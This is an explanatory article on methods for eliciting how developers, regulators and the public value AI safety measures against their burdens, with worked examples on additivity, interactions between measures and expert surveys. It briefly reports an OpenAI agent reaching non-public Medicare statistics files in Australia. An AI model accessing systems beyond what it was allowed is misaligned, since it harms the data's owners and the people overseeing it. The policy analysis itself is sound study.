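# Elicitation of stakeholder preferences over AI safety measures and burdens

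## What is being asked, and of whom

Elicitation of stakeholder preferences over AI safety measures means asking people affected by AI safety rules how much they value each rule and how much cost or inconvenience they would accept to have it. Researchers ask AI developers, regulators and members of the public. They use rating scales, expert panels, polls and experiments in which respondents choose between hypothetical policies. These methods come mostly from economics, market research and environmental policy, fields with long experience of valuing things that have no price. People can't buy an audit of an AI model or a month's delay in the release of a dangerous one in a shop, so a government that wants to know what these are worth to them usually has to ask.

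### A regulator's choice

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, got into a website that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It reached both public and non-public files, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. OpenAI told the government in September, and on 10 November ministers announced that they would legislate. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Piper Alderman's account of the announcement, lists six duties for "frontier" companies, which make the most capable models. They would have to maintain security controls, identify and manage serious risks, let independent evaluators examine their models, notify the government rapidly of incidents, publish a safety and security framework, and respond to new standards as the technology changes.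 A new regulator would enforce these duties with penalties, the size of which has not been settled.

Most of the details that determine the burden on developers are undecided. Ministers have not said which companies count as frontier, what counts as an incident, how fast "rapidly" is, or how far an evaluator may look into a model that its owner regards as a trade secret. Each of these decisions affects how strict a measure will be. An evaluator who may only send questions to a model and read the replies places little burden on the developer but may miss a good deal. The Australian parliament's committee on AI has since recommended evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems, as Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports, who would see far more of what the company wants to keep to itself. A short deadline for incident reports gives early warning but leads to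 more mistaken reports. A capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, imposes almost no burden until a model reaches it, when the developer may lose the whole product.

Lawmakers elsewhere have chosen different measures from a similar set of options. Tam's *United States*, an overview of American rules, describes a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028, and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, identifies ten gaps in national safeguards, including the lack of risk thresholds, mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt deployments.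 Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for legislators, warns that few measures come without trade-offs, since a rule that restricts an AI system's dangerous abilities may also weaken useful ones.

### Terms

A *measure* is a safety practice or rule that a developer adopts, either by choice or because the law requires it. A *burden* is a disadvantage the measure imposes on those who must comply, such as expense, delay, lost capability or the disclosure of secrets. A *package* is a set of measures that apply together, as Australia's six duties would. Packages are more complicated because one measure can change the value of another. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, acknowledges that many of its recommendations depend on or benefit from whistleblower protection, transparency rules and clear liability.

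*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026), a survey of seven countries, treats preferences as comparative evaluations that are stable enough to guide decisions but sensitive to context and information. Someone who prefers audits prefers them to something else, such as another measure, a cheaper product or an earlier release. *Elicitation* is any structured way of getting people to reveal how they make such comparisons.

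Researchers infer a *stated preference* from stakeholders' answers to questions and a *revealed preference* from their conduct. The Australian case has an example of each. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like its June breach, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). But with no such requirement in force, OpenAI had taken about three months to report that breach, and it apologised for the delay, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

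Kwon had reason to sound cooperative, but the delay isn't clear evidence of the company's preferences either. A company may keep quiet because it values secrecy, because its staff were slow to grasp what had happened, or because nobody had decided who should notify the Australian government. Conduct also reveals preferences only about choices people have already faced. Ordinary citizens have never had to choose between a cheaper chatbot and an audited one, and no developer has yet operated under Australia's six duties. For most of the measures now under debate, stated preferences are the only kind available.

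Economists summarise preferences with *utility*, a number assigned to each option so that the options a person prefers get higher numbers. If someone prefers package A to package B, then U(A), the utility of A, is greater than U(B). The units of utility have no meaning by themselves.

*Willingness to pay* turns it into an amount. It is the most that a person would give up to obtain a measure. Suppose someone has income y and is considering a measure m. Her willingness to pay is the sum t at which

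U(y − t, with m) = U(y, without m).

At that price, she is as well off paying for the measure as going without it, and at any higher price she would rather go without. The amount need not be in dollars. A regulator might give up weeks of earlier access to a useful model, and a user might give up some of the model's abilities. For a party that would rather not have the measure, often the developer, the equivalent is the least compensation it would accept for tolerating the measure, which economists call willingness to accept.

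### Developers, regulators and the public

Developers know most about the burdens because they know what a week's delay costs, which tests they already run and what an auditor would find. They also have the most to lose from answering candidly. Two people familiar with talks in autumn 2026 between evaluators and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Developers have obvious reasons to overstate the cost of an audit in a survey and to say they favour audits when asked in public.

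Safety rules also benefit developers, since a common rule binds their competitors and a single national rule may spare them from following different state rules. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal law that Anthropic shared with members of the US Congress. The draft would require testing, outside review, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and would override some state laws on the same subjects. The balance of benefits and burdens also differs between developers. Anthropic's underlying proposal covers only developers of very large models whose yearly revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, so smaller firms would carry none of its burdens.

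Regulators, together with the ministers and legislators who give them their powers, know what a law can enforce and what has worked in other industries, but they cannot see inside the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, relies on voluntary cooperation, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that this guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. Regulators stand to gain information and the power to act, but people will blame them for failing to prevent a disaster and for stifling growth. The committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. A regulator's answers are harder to interpret than a citizen's because they mix the official's own judgement, the agency's interest and a guess at what voters want.

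The public bears the harm if safeguards fail, and gets later, more expensive or less capable products if safeguards are more burdensome than necessary. Most people know little about how audits work, but they know how much risk they will accept, and experts can't determine that for them. Their preferences also differ. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did.

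Researchers also often question academics and non-profit staff who study AI risk. Their answers are useful as informed forecasts, but they are not the preferences of a group that bears the burden of safety measures, because these experts mostly do not bear that burden.

### Four different questions

"What do you think of mandatory audits?" can mean at least four things.

| Question | Asked about a third-party audit | Kind of answer |
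|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | How much would an audit before release lower the chance of serious harm? | A forecast, which may be wrong |
| Is it feasible? | Could auditors do the job with today's methods and staff? | A judgement about present means |
| Do you support it? | Should the law require such audits? | An attitude |
| How much would you give up for it? | How many weeks' delay would you accept to have the audit done? | An amount |

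Surveys often conflate a measure's feasibility, its effectiveness and people's support for it. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts whether various measures would reduce risk and included "Not feasible" among the possible answers. A respondent who thought a measure impractical today but excellent in principle had to choose which opinion to give. Answers about support also partly reflect beliefs about effectiveness, since people tend to agree with rules that sound as if they would help.

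Survey respondents can support a proposal without giving anything up. When Lundgren and Tallberg had people rate hypothetical regulatory proposals on a seven-point scale, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint on average. A minister who saw only these ratings would conclude that the public favours everything. The same study also made respondents choose between two proposals at a time, and their choices showed clear differences, the largest in favour of safety over innovation. But the proposals could only put safety or innovation first, without specifying a sum of money or a length of delay, so the answers show which the public prefers but not how much of one people would trade for the other.

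A rule-maker needs to know the rate at which people would trade a burden for a safety measure, because burdens come in amounts. Two citizens might both "strongly agree" that developers should submit to audits, though one would wait at most two extra weeks for a new model in return and the other six months. Their ratings are identical, but they would vote on opposite sides of an audit that takes three months. An answer can be weighed against a burden only if it is in the same units, such as weeks or dollars.

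The other three questions still matter, partly because a person's willingness to pay depends on her beliefs. For a small risk, her willingness to pay for a measure is roughly the reduction in risk she expects from it, multiplied by what avoiding the harm is worth to her. Take two invented respondents who would each pay $50 a year for audits. The first believes that audits lower the yearly chance of some harm by half a percentage point, and values avoiding that harm at $10,000. The second expects a reduction of only a twentieth of a point but values avoiding the harm at $100,000. If a good study then showed that the true reduction is a tenth of a point, the first respondent's figure should drop to $10 and the second's should rise to $100. A researcher who had recorded only the two $50 answers could not have predicted these changes, or told a disagreement about facts from a disagreement about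 what matters.

### What the answers are for

One use of stakeholder preferences is in drafting documents such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code in consultation with many parties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report on the Act's enforcement. Ratings of effectiveness and feasibility are very useful early in this kind of drafting, when the drafters must cut a long list of candidate measures to a short one. They help much less when the drafters decide how strict each remaining measure should be.

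Deciding how strict a safety measure should be requires weighing its costs against its benefits, with or without figures. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, the US government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed certain kinds of threat and could foreseeably, in the near term, cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or gravely injure more than 50 people. Whoever picks such numbers is deciding how much harm justifies stopping a product. Elicited values could show whether the people exposed to the harm would choose the same thresholds. They could not settle what the thresholds should be, and the British committee is firm that decisions about acceptable risk belong to a government accountable to Parliament. Companies now do much of this deciding themselves. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*,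 a summary of the committee's findings, notes that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

Elicited values can also help parties find deals. A bargain is possible when one side can give up something that it values little and the other side values a lot, but neither can see this until both have said what things are worth to them. The Australian committee's proposal on incident reports is a bargain of this kind. Regulators could not base penalties on information that the law requires a company to report about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate by other means. The company would have much less fear of reporting, and the regulator would give up little that it would otherwise have had.

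Audits may also leave room for trade-offs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied three things an auditor might ask for: access to a model's internal workings, the number of queries, and computing capacity. For measuring how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra queries and computing capacity improved the result more than access did. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off a false response as the model's own. For detecting lies told by large language models, access to one internal layer was crucial and deeper access mattered much less. A developer that wants to keep its model's internals private could therefore offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, and the auditor might lose nothing by accepting. These were simulations, and the first two tasks used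 small models built for the purpose, so the trade-offs in a real audit of a leading system may differ. The simulations also don't measure developers' preferences, such as what a developer would want in return for opening up that one layer.

Expert surveys and Delphi panels deal mainly with whether measures work and whether anyone can carry them out. In a Delphi panel, experts answer over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's replies. Polls and citizens' assemblies record what the public supports, while choice experiments and money valuations try to measure what people would give up. What developers and regulators say can be checked against what they do. A smaller group of methods covers whole packages of measures at once.

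## When the values of single measures can be added up

Most of these methods ask about one measure at a time, while governments adopt measures in packages. A researcher who knows what a citizen would give up for audits, and what she would give up for incident reports, still has to work out what she would give up for both. The obvious way is to add the two amounts. If v(i) is the value of measure i adopted alone, and S is a package, the additive rule is

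v(S) = the sum of v(i) over every measure i in S,

where having no measures at all counts as zero. If the rule holds, elicitation is cheap. Six answers would fix the value of all 63 packages that the Australian parliament could put together from its six proposed duties.

### The condition for adding

The values of single measures can be added up if each measure is worth the same whatever else is in force. In symbols, v(S and i) − v(S) = v(i) for every package S that lacks i. An interviewer can check this by asking how much of one objective a person would give up for a fixed gain on another, a trade-off question described in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993). Suppose an official says she would accept a three-week delay to a model's release in return for an audit. The interviewer then asks what delay she would accept if incident reporting were already law. If she still says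 three weeks, reporting makes no difference to how she trades audits against delay.

When every trade-off passes this test, whichever features are traded and whichever stay fixed, decision theorists call the features *mutually preferentially independent*. Engel and Wellman's *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) states a theorem from the economist Gérard Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), that a sum of separate values can represent a person's preferences if and only if the features are mutually preferentially independent. The proof also needs some background conditions, which Bouyssou and Pirlot spell out in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*. In the simplest version, at least three features must matter to the person, and they must vary finely enough that a change in one can exactly offset a change in another.

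Many safety measures, such as a whistleblower law, are either in place or not, and don't come in fine degrees. For these, independence is still necessary for additive values but no longer sufficient. Bouyssou and Pirlot construct a ranking of nine options that passes every independence check, although no set of additive values fits it. Their practical test turns choices into inequalities. If someone prefers audits plus reporting to thresholds plus whistleblower protection, then v(audits) + v(reporting) must exceed v(thresholds) + v(whistleblower protection). A computer can search for values that satisfy all of a person's inequalities at once, and if there are none, no additive score can represent that person's preferences.

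Adding up what a person would pay for each measure requires a stricter condition, because money then becomes one of the features. The amount she would pay for one measure must not depend on which other measures she already has. Engel and Wellman think this rarely holds in practice, even for ordinary goods. For example, a hard drive buyer may care more about speed if the drive is large, and may treat a strong warranty as a partial substitute for reliability.

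Ratings of importance are even less suitable for adding. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to build an additive score by asking whether one attribute is "more important" than another. In an additive score, v(audits) is the value of moving from no audit to one particular kind of audit. An audit by questionnaire is a small step and an audit with employee-like access is a large one, so if the kind isn't specified, a rating of "very important" for audits can't be added to other ratings.

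### Complements and substitutes

The *interaction* between measures A and B is the amount by which the additive rule misses:

interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B).

Two measures are complements if the interaction term between them is positive, meaning each is worth more when the other is in force, and substitutes if it is negative.

In an invented case, a regulator is considering capability thresholds and third-party audits for one developer. All amounts are in millions of dollars so that values and burdens are comparable.

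| | Value to the regulator | Burden on the developer | Value minus burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds alone | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Audits alone | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Both adopted together | 10 | 5 | +5 |

Neither measure is worth its burden on its own, and adding them up gives a larger shortfall, with a value of 4 against a burden of 6. As a package, they have a value of 10 and a burden of 5, so the interaction adds 6 to the value and takes 1 off the burden. The value rises because each measure needs the other. Without audits, the developer decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold, and without thresholds, an auditor may find a dangerous ability that nobody has a duty to act on. The burden falls because the same tests can serve for both. An official who asked about each measure separately, and dropped whatever wasn't worth its burden,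 would end up with neither.

The table also shows that the value of audits depends on whether there are thresholds. Audits are worth 3 without thresholds and 9 with them (10 − 1), while thresholds are worth 1 without audits and 7 with them (10 − 3). If a survey question doesn't mention the other measures, respondents have to make their own assumptions about them. If half of a panel of like-minded officials assumes thresholds exist and the other half assumes they don't, their average value for audits will be 6, which is wrong in both cases. If everyone assumes the other measure already exists, their answers will add up to 9 + 7 = 16, but the package is worth only 10. Adding can therefore overstate the value of complements as well as understate it.

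Substitutes are probably just as common among safety measures, because many of them guard against the same failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer can install two filters against dangerous requests, and that one stops 90% of them and the other 80%. Out of 100 dangerous requests, the 90% filter lets 10 through and the other filter stops 8 of those, so the pair stops 98%. The additive rule would give 170%, which is impossible. The interaction is 98 − 170 = −72 percentage points. The 80% filter stops 80 of the 100 requests on its own, but only 8 when added to the 90% filter. If a regulator would pay $1,000 for each request stopped, her willingness to pay for the 80% filter falls from $80,000 to $8,000.

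The 98% figure assumes that the filters fail independently, meaning that the second stops the same share of what the first misses as it does of everything else. If the same trick fools both, the pair may stop no more than 90%. If each filter is strong exactly where the other is weak, they could stop everything. Engineers can find the actual rate by testing the filters together, but not by surveying citizens about their values.

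### The choice of scale

The interaction between the filters disappears if one measures their effect on the logarithm of the remaining risk. The 90% filter divides the remaining risk by 10 and the 80% filter divides it by 5, so together they divide it by 50. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the base-10 logarithms of these factors add up: 1 + 0.70 = 1.70. The filters are exactly additive on this scale, although they are strong substitutes when measured by the number of failures they stop.

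Bouyssou and Pirlot explain that if a score only has to put options in the right order, any transformation that preserves the order works as well as the original, so an additive score can be rewritten as a multiplicative one. This no longer works if the differences between scores carry meaning. They do for a rule-maker, who has to compare the gain from a measure with its burden. On the logarithmic scale, cutting 100 dangerous incidents to 20 counts the same as cutting 10 to 2. But eighty fewer incidents can justify a much larger burden than eight fewer, unless the people exposed care only about proportions. So if burdens are in dollars, the value of measures has to be in dollars too, and the filters are substitutes again.

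The unit of burden can also create an interaction. A citizen might think two measures unrelated and accept three weeks' delay for either one, yet refuse six weeks for both because the sixth week of waiting bothers her more than the first. A researcher who measures burden in weeks could then wrongly conclude that she sees the measures as substitutes.

Some interactions remain under every change of scale that keeps the options in order. In the thresholds-and-audits example, once burdens are subtracted, adding thresholds lowers the total value when there are no audits (from 0 to −1) and raises it when there are (from −1 to +5). No such change of scale can remove this reversal. The regulator's values before subtracting burdens contain no reversal. From lowest to highest, she ranks no measures, thresholds, audits, and both together, and the additive values 0, 1, 3 and 4 would produce the same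 ranking. Asking her only to rank the four options would therefore not reveal that she valued the package at 10.

### Where interactions come from

Some interactions come from the technical effects of the measures. The two filters overlap because they catch many of the same requests. Goyal and colleagues found another technical interaction in simulated fairness audits, where more queries could make up for less access. These interactions are matters of fact, and a respondent's view of them is a forecast.

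Enforcement can also make the value of one measure depend on another. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models a regulator who sets how open an AI model must be to count as open-source, and so escape certain duties, and sets a penalty for models that fall short. The developer then picks an openness level between 0 and 1, and pays the penalty if that level is below the threshold. With no penalty, the threshold has no effect, however strict it is. It also follows from the paper's cost formula that with a threshold of zero, every model qualifies and even a huge penalty never applies. Each measure is worth nothing alone, so all the value comes from their interaction. Many real measures work like this. While the penalties for Australia's six duties remain unsettled, anyone who asks citizens what those duties are worth is asking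 about requirements without specifying the penalties for breaking them.

One measure can also raise or lower the cost of complying with another. A developer that runs dangerous-capability tests for its own thresholds can give the results to an auditor, so the audit costs less than it would alone. Other measures can cost more together than the sum of their separate costs. Engel and Wellman give the example of a manufacturer who finds it harder to speed up a large hard drive than a small one. In AI, two measures that need the same few security engineers in the week before a release may delay the release by more than the sum of their separate delays.

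Finally, people may like some combinations better than others. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a diner who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so her preference between the wines depends on the main course. A citizen might likewise want some duties on developers and some on the businesses that use their models, because she thinks it unfair for either to bear the whole burden. Only she can report this kind of interaction. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that many decision analysts blame such cases on a poorly chosen list of features. On that view, an interviewer should add the citizen's concern for fairness to the list as a separate feature. Revising the list also works for some technical interactions. A regulator who knows that thresholds are nearly useless without audits can ask about "audited thresholds" as a single measure.

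### Regulating one company or two

Companies also react to rules that bind other companies, which produces interactions that neither an engineer nor a citizen would notice. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a regulator and two firms. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator may set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either firm or both. The firms then agree on how to share the revenue. Next, the generalist brings the technology to some level of safety, and the specialist raises it further or leaves it there. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

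In the simplest version of the game, safety is the only thing that sells, and revenue equals the final safety level. If b is the level that the generalist reaches, s the final level, and d the generalist's share of revenue, the profits are

generalist: d × s − b²,

specialist: (1 − d) × s − (s − b)².

Because of the squares, each added unit of safety costs more than the last. With no regulation and equal shares, the generalist raises safety to 0.25, the specialist adds another 0.25, and each earns 3/16, or about 0.188. With shares still equal, the formulas give these results under different floors.

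| Floors | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist only, at 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist only, at 1 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0.000 |
| Generalist only, at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist at 0.5 and specialist at 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Only the floor of 0.49 backfires. It is just below the safety level that the firms would have reached without a rule. Because the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 whatever happens, the generalist invests nothing, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been with no floor. In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the firms renegotiate their shares once they know the rule. The generalist then takes about 88% of the revenue and does some of the work, but safety is still 0.49. They prove that for every division of revenue in which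 both firms get something, some weak floor on the specialist alone has this effect. Safety falls by only 0.01 in their example, and a floor at or above the unregulated level can never reduce it.

With floors on both firms, at 0.5 and 1, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did with no regulation. They would not reach this outcome by themselves. Each gains if both invest more, but once the generalist has invested, the specialist earns more by investing less than it promised. The floors hold the specialist to its promise, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

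Adding the values of separate measures gives the wrong result for the specialist's profits. A floor on the generalist alone raises them by 0.125, and a floor of 1 on the specialist alone lowers them by 0.188. A specialist who answered two separate questions truthfully would therefore report a combined loss of about 0.063, but the package gives it a gain of about 0.063. For the generalist, addition overstates the gain. The separate answers add up to 0.164, but the package gives it only 0.063.

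A more elaborate version of the game, which includes performance as well as safety, represents shared and stacking costs with a cross-term that is positive if the two efforts get in each other's way and negative if they help each other. For instance, if one unit of safety and one of performance each cost 1 alone, a cross-term of 0.5 raises the cost of the pair from 2 to 3, and a cross-term of −0.5 lowers it to 1. In Laufer and colleagues' simulations with safety floors for both firms, a negative cross-term led the firms to exceed the required safety level. When the regulator set a floor for only one firm and the cross-term was high, the regulated firm worked on safety and the other on performance.

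These results are theoretical, and it is uncertain how much of them carries over to real AI companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not find backfiring in a model with one provider and several competing downstream firms. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. In his model, minimum safety rules for either the provider or the downstream firms increase investment in safety, though strict rules cut profits and might drive the provider out of the market. He considers only lower-impact errors, such as bad advice or toxic output, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The values of single measures can't be added up in Tsoy's model either, because safety training by the provider and by a downstream firm reduces the same accidents, with diminishing returns, so the more one of them does,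 the less the other's effort is worth.

Legislators already divide duties between companies in this way. The EU's AI Act puts separate obligations on the providers of general-purpose models, the providers of systems built on them and the businesses that deploy those systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that system providers depend on model providers for information about a model's limitations, while model providers can't foresee every risk that arises once someone builds the model into an agent with particular tools. A duty to manage risks downstream is therefore worth more when the upstream company has a duty to share what it knows. A survey that asks a system provider only about its own duty will miss this dependence.

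### Too many packages

Respondents cannot judge every possible package of measures, although that would be the safe course if any measure might interact with any other. A list of 27 measures, a plausible length for an expert survey, contains 351 pairs (27 × 26 ÷ 2). Each measure can be in or out of a package, so there are 2^27 (about 134 million) possible packages. A respondent who judged one package a minute without stopping would need about 255 years.

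Asking only about single measures and pairs takes 378 questions, which is far too many for one person but feasible for a large panel that shares them out. Pairs don't always suffice, because three measures can interact even when no two of them do. For example, reports of dangerous incidents, inspectors to follow them up and penalties for what the inspectors find may be worth little in pairs but a great deal together. There are 2,925 possible triples among 27 measures.

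Additive scoring is popular because it avoids the need to model interactions between measures, but this can make it less accurate. Engel and Wellman simulated auctions with randomly generated buyers and sellers whose preferences contained interactions. Some auctions let traders express these interactions, while others forced them to use the closest additive approximation. Under most conditions, the traders gained significantly more in total when they could express the interactions. Because the preferences were random, the size of this difference is a poor guide to how much additive scoring would lose for safety rules, where some interactions may be much stronger and most are probably close to zero.

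If most interactions are negligible, researchers need to find the few that matter before writing the questionnaire. If engineers and lawyers could sort the 27 measures into nine groups of three, with interactions only inside each group, there would be seven possible packages per group, and 63 questions would cover them all. But a mistaken grouping would hide an interaction, just as adding up the values of single measures does. The design of a choice experiment can also hide interactions, because respondents see only a selection of the possible packages. For a short list like Australia's six duties, an interviewer could skip the sorting and ask about all 15 pairs.

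## Expert surveys and Delphi panels

Surveys of AI experts have mostly asked about measures one at a time, usually whether the respondent agrees that companies should adopt them. These questions are quick to answer, so one questionnaire can cover several dozen measures. But the answers don't show how much a single measure is worth to respondents, and they are a poor basis for estimating the worth of a package.

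### Agreement ratings

Researchers collect agreement ratings by showing people a statement, such as that AI companies should commission third-party audits, and asking them to pick a point on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". With a five-point scale, they usually code the answers from −2 to 2. They then report the average and the share of respondents who agreed somewhat or strongly.

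An early example is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), which surveyed 51 of 92 invited experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. They rated 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Ratings ran from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The mean rating was positive for every practice, with an overall mean of 1.39 and a low of 0.4 for notifying other companies. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices each had 98% agreement, including third-party audits and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

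The 98% figure shows that almost none of these experts opposed audits, but it doesn't show how much any of them would give up to have one. Experts agree with a statement if the practice seems worth the burden they imagine, even if only barely. Suppose all 100 experts on a panel would accept a delay of up to one day in a model's release for incident reporting. Eighty would accept up to 90 days for an audit, and the other twenty would accept no delay for one. Incident reporting would get 100% agreement and audits 80%, yet the average delay the panel would accept is one day for incident reporting and 72 days for audits.

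Average codes have a similar problem because the scale ends at 2. Risk assessment before release averaged 1.9 in the 2023 survey, so any respondents who thought another practice was worth ten times as much could not have expressed that.

Vague wording probably raised the ratings too. The survey paper suggests that experts would probably have agreed less if the statements had specified exactly how to carry out each practice, but it calls the high level of agreement "a feature, not a bug", since others can build best practices, standards and regulations on it. Company staff agreed more strongly (a mean of 1.54) than academics did (1.16), although companies bear the burden of the practices. Company staff may know better what the practices achieve. They may also have agreed more because many of the statements described things that companies were already doing or had said they would do, so they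 were partly rating their employers' own plans.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) covers one kind of measure in much more detail. The researchers sent 98 statements about thresholds to 379 experts in autumn 2024. Only 166 took part and 116 finished, so the first statements have about 160 answers each and the last about 113. There was more disagreement than in 2023. Most participants agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a company has crossed a threshold, that companies should report crossing one, and that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They were divided over the role of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. They also disagreed about how many tiers of thresholds there should be and how to justify a particular level.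 Basing risk thresholds on people's preferences ranked last among nine possible justifications.

Some of these answers imply that the value of one safety measure depends on another. Participants agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold, and that current tests of models' abilities are limited. Both points suggest that a threshold is worth more when outsiders check it, but an agreement scale can't measure how much more. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether thresholds were appropriate, and that participants may have inferred that they were.

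### Ratings of 27 measures against four risks

Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts to take a survey in 2024, and 76 responded. The survey covered 27 measures and asked about each one for four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. Academics and non-profit staff made up four-fifths of respondents.

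Rating the measures separately for each risk shows differences that a single overall rating would hide. Restrictions on a model's capabilities rank seventh of the 27 measures for protecting critical sectors, but second to last for preventing bias. Incident reporting ranks first for three of the four risks, with up to 91% agreement, but sixth for bias. An expert's overall opinion of a measure therefore depends partly on which risk worries her most.

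The survey probably overstates how much experts agreed that the measures were feasible. No more than about 9% of respondents ticked "Not feasible" for any measure, and Uuk and colleagues concluded that at least 91% considered each measure feasible. But that 91% includes people who answered "I don't know", as well as any who doubted that a measure was practical but used their one answer to rate its effectiveness. Among the 24 experts who commented on feasibility in their own words, several were sceptical of risk assessments carried out before a company starts developing a model, because nobody can yet forecast a model's capabilities well.

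Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This kept respondents from marking down a good measure because they expected a weak regulator. It also means that they rated the value of adding measure i to competent enforcement E, or v(E and i) − v(E), which may be much larger than v(i), the value of the measure alone.

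### Choosing the best ten

Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to choose the ten of 27 measures that together would reduce systemic risks the most. If the experts had chosen at random, each measure would have appeared on about 37% of the lists. Some measures did much better or worse in these lists than in the individual ratings.

| Measure | Rank when rated alone, across the four risks | Rank by number of picks | Share of experts who picked it |
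|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before release | 2nd to 8th | 1st | 64% |
| Whistleblower protections | 5th to 11th | 3rd | 54% |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 19th to 24th | 6th | 46% |
| Advanced information security | 17th to 23rd | 10th | 41% |
| Advanced model access for vetted outside researchers | 1st to 6th | 14th | 39% |
| Vetted researcher access | 3rd to 12th | 15th | 36% |
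| Transparent governance structures | 9th to 17th | 20th | 32% |

Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts found prohibiting high-stakes applications more effective when paired with other measures, and that some of the measures that fell may add less once others are in place. If so, the prohibition complements other measures, and those that add less are substitutes. But they warn that the survey was complex and that the shifts may only reflect inconsistent answers. Respondents had to give 108 ratings in addition to the list of ten.

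The prohibition could also have risen without any interaction or inconsistency, because the individual rankings count mild and strong agreement alike. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 66% of the experts agreed that risk assessments before development would help, and 55% agreed that prohibiting high-stakes applications would. However, 34% strongly agreed about the prohibition, compared with 24% for the assessments. When the experts chose ten measures, 46% included the prohibition and 34% the assessments. A measure that divides opinion can therefore appear on many lists because its supporters feel strongly about it.

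Strength of agreement doesn't explain the fall of access for outside researchers, since 45% of the experts strongly agreed that advanced model access would reduce those same risks. The measures may instead be substitutes. Audits, researcher access and advanced model access all let outsiders examine a developer's models, so an expert who has already chosen audits may think the other two would add little.

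Counting how many experts picked each measure can't settle this, even if every expert answered with perfect consistency. For example, two panels could each have four experts, with each expert picking two measures from a list of four.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 and 2 pick | audits and thresholds | audits and filters |
| Experts 3 and 4 pick | incident reports and filters | incident reports and thresholds |

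In both panels, half of the experts pick each measure, so the totals are identical. But in Panel A the experts who pick audits also pick thresholds, while in Panel B no expert picks both.

In the real survey, about 49 of the 76 experts picked audits, and about 34 picked thresholds at which a developer must stop. Those add up to 83, so at least seven experts must have picked both, and as many as 34 may have. If the two choices were unrelated, about 22 would have picked both, or slightly fewer because each expert had only ten picks. An overlap of 34 would suggest that the experts saw audits and thresholds as complements, and an overlap of seven would suggest that they saw them as substitutes.

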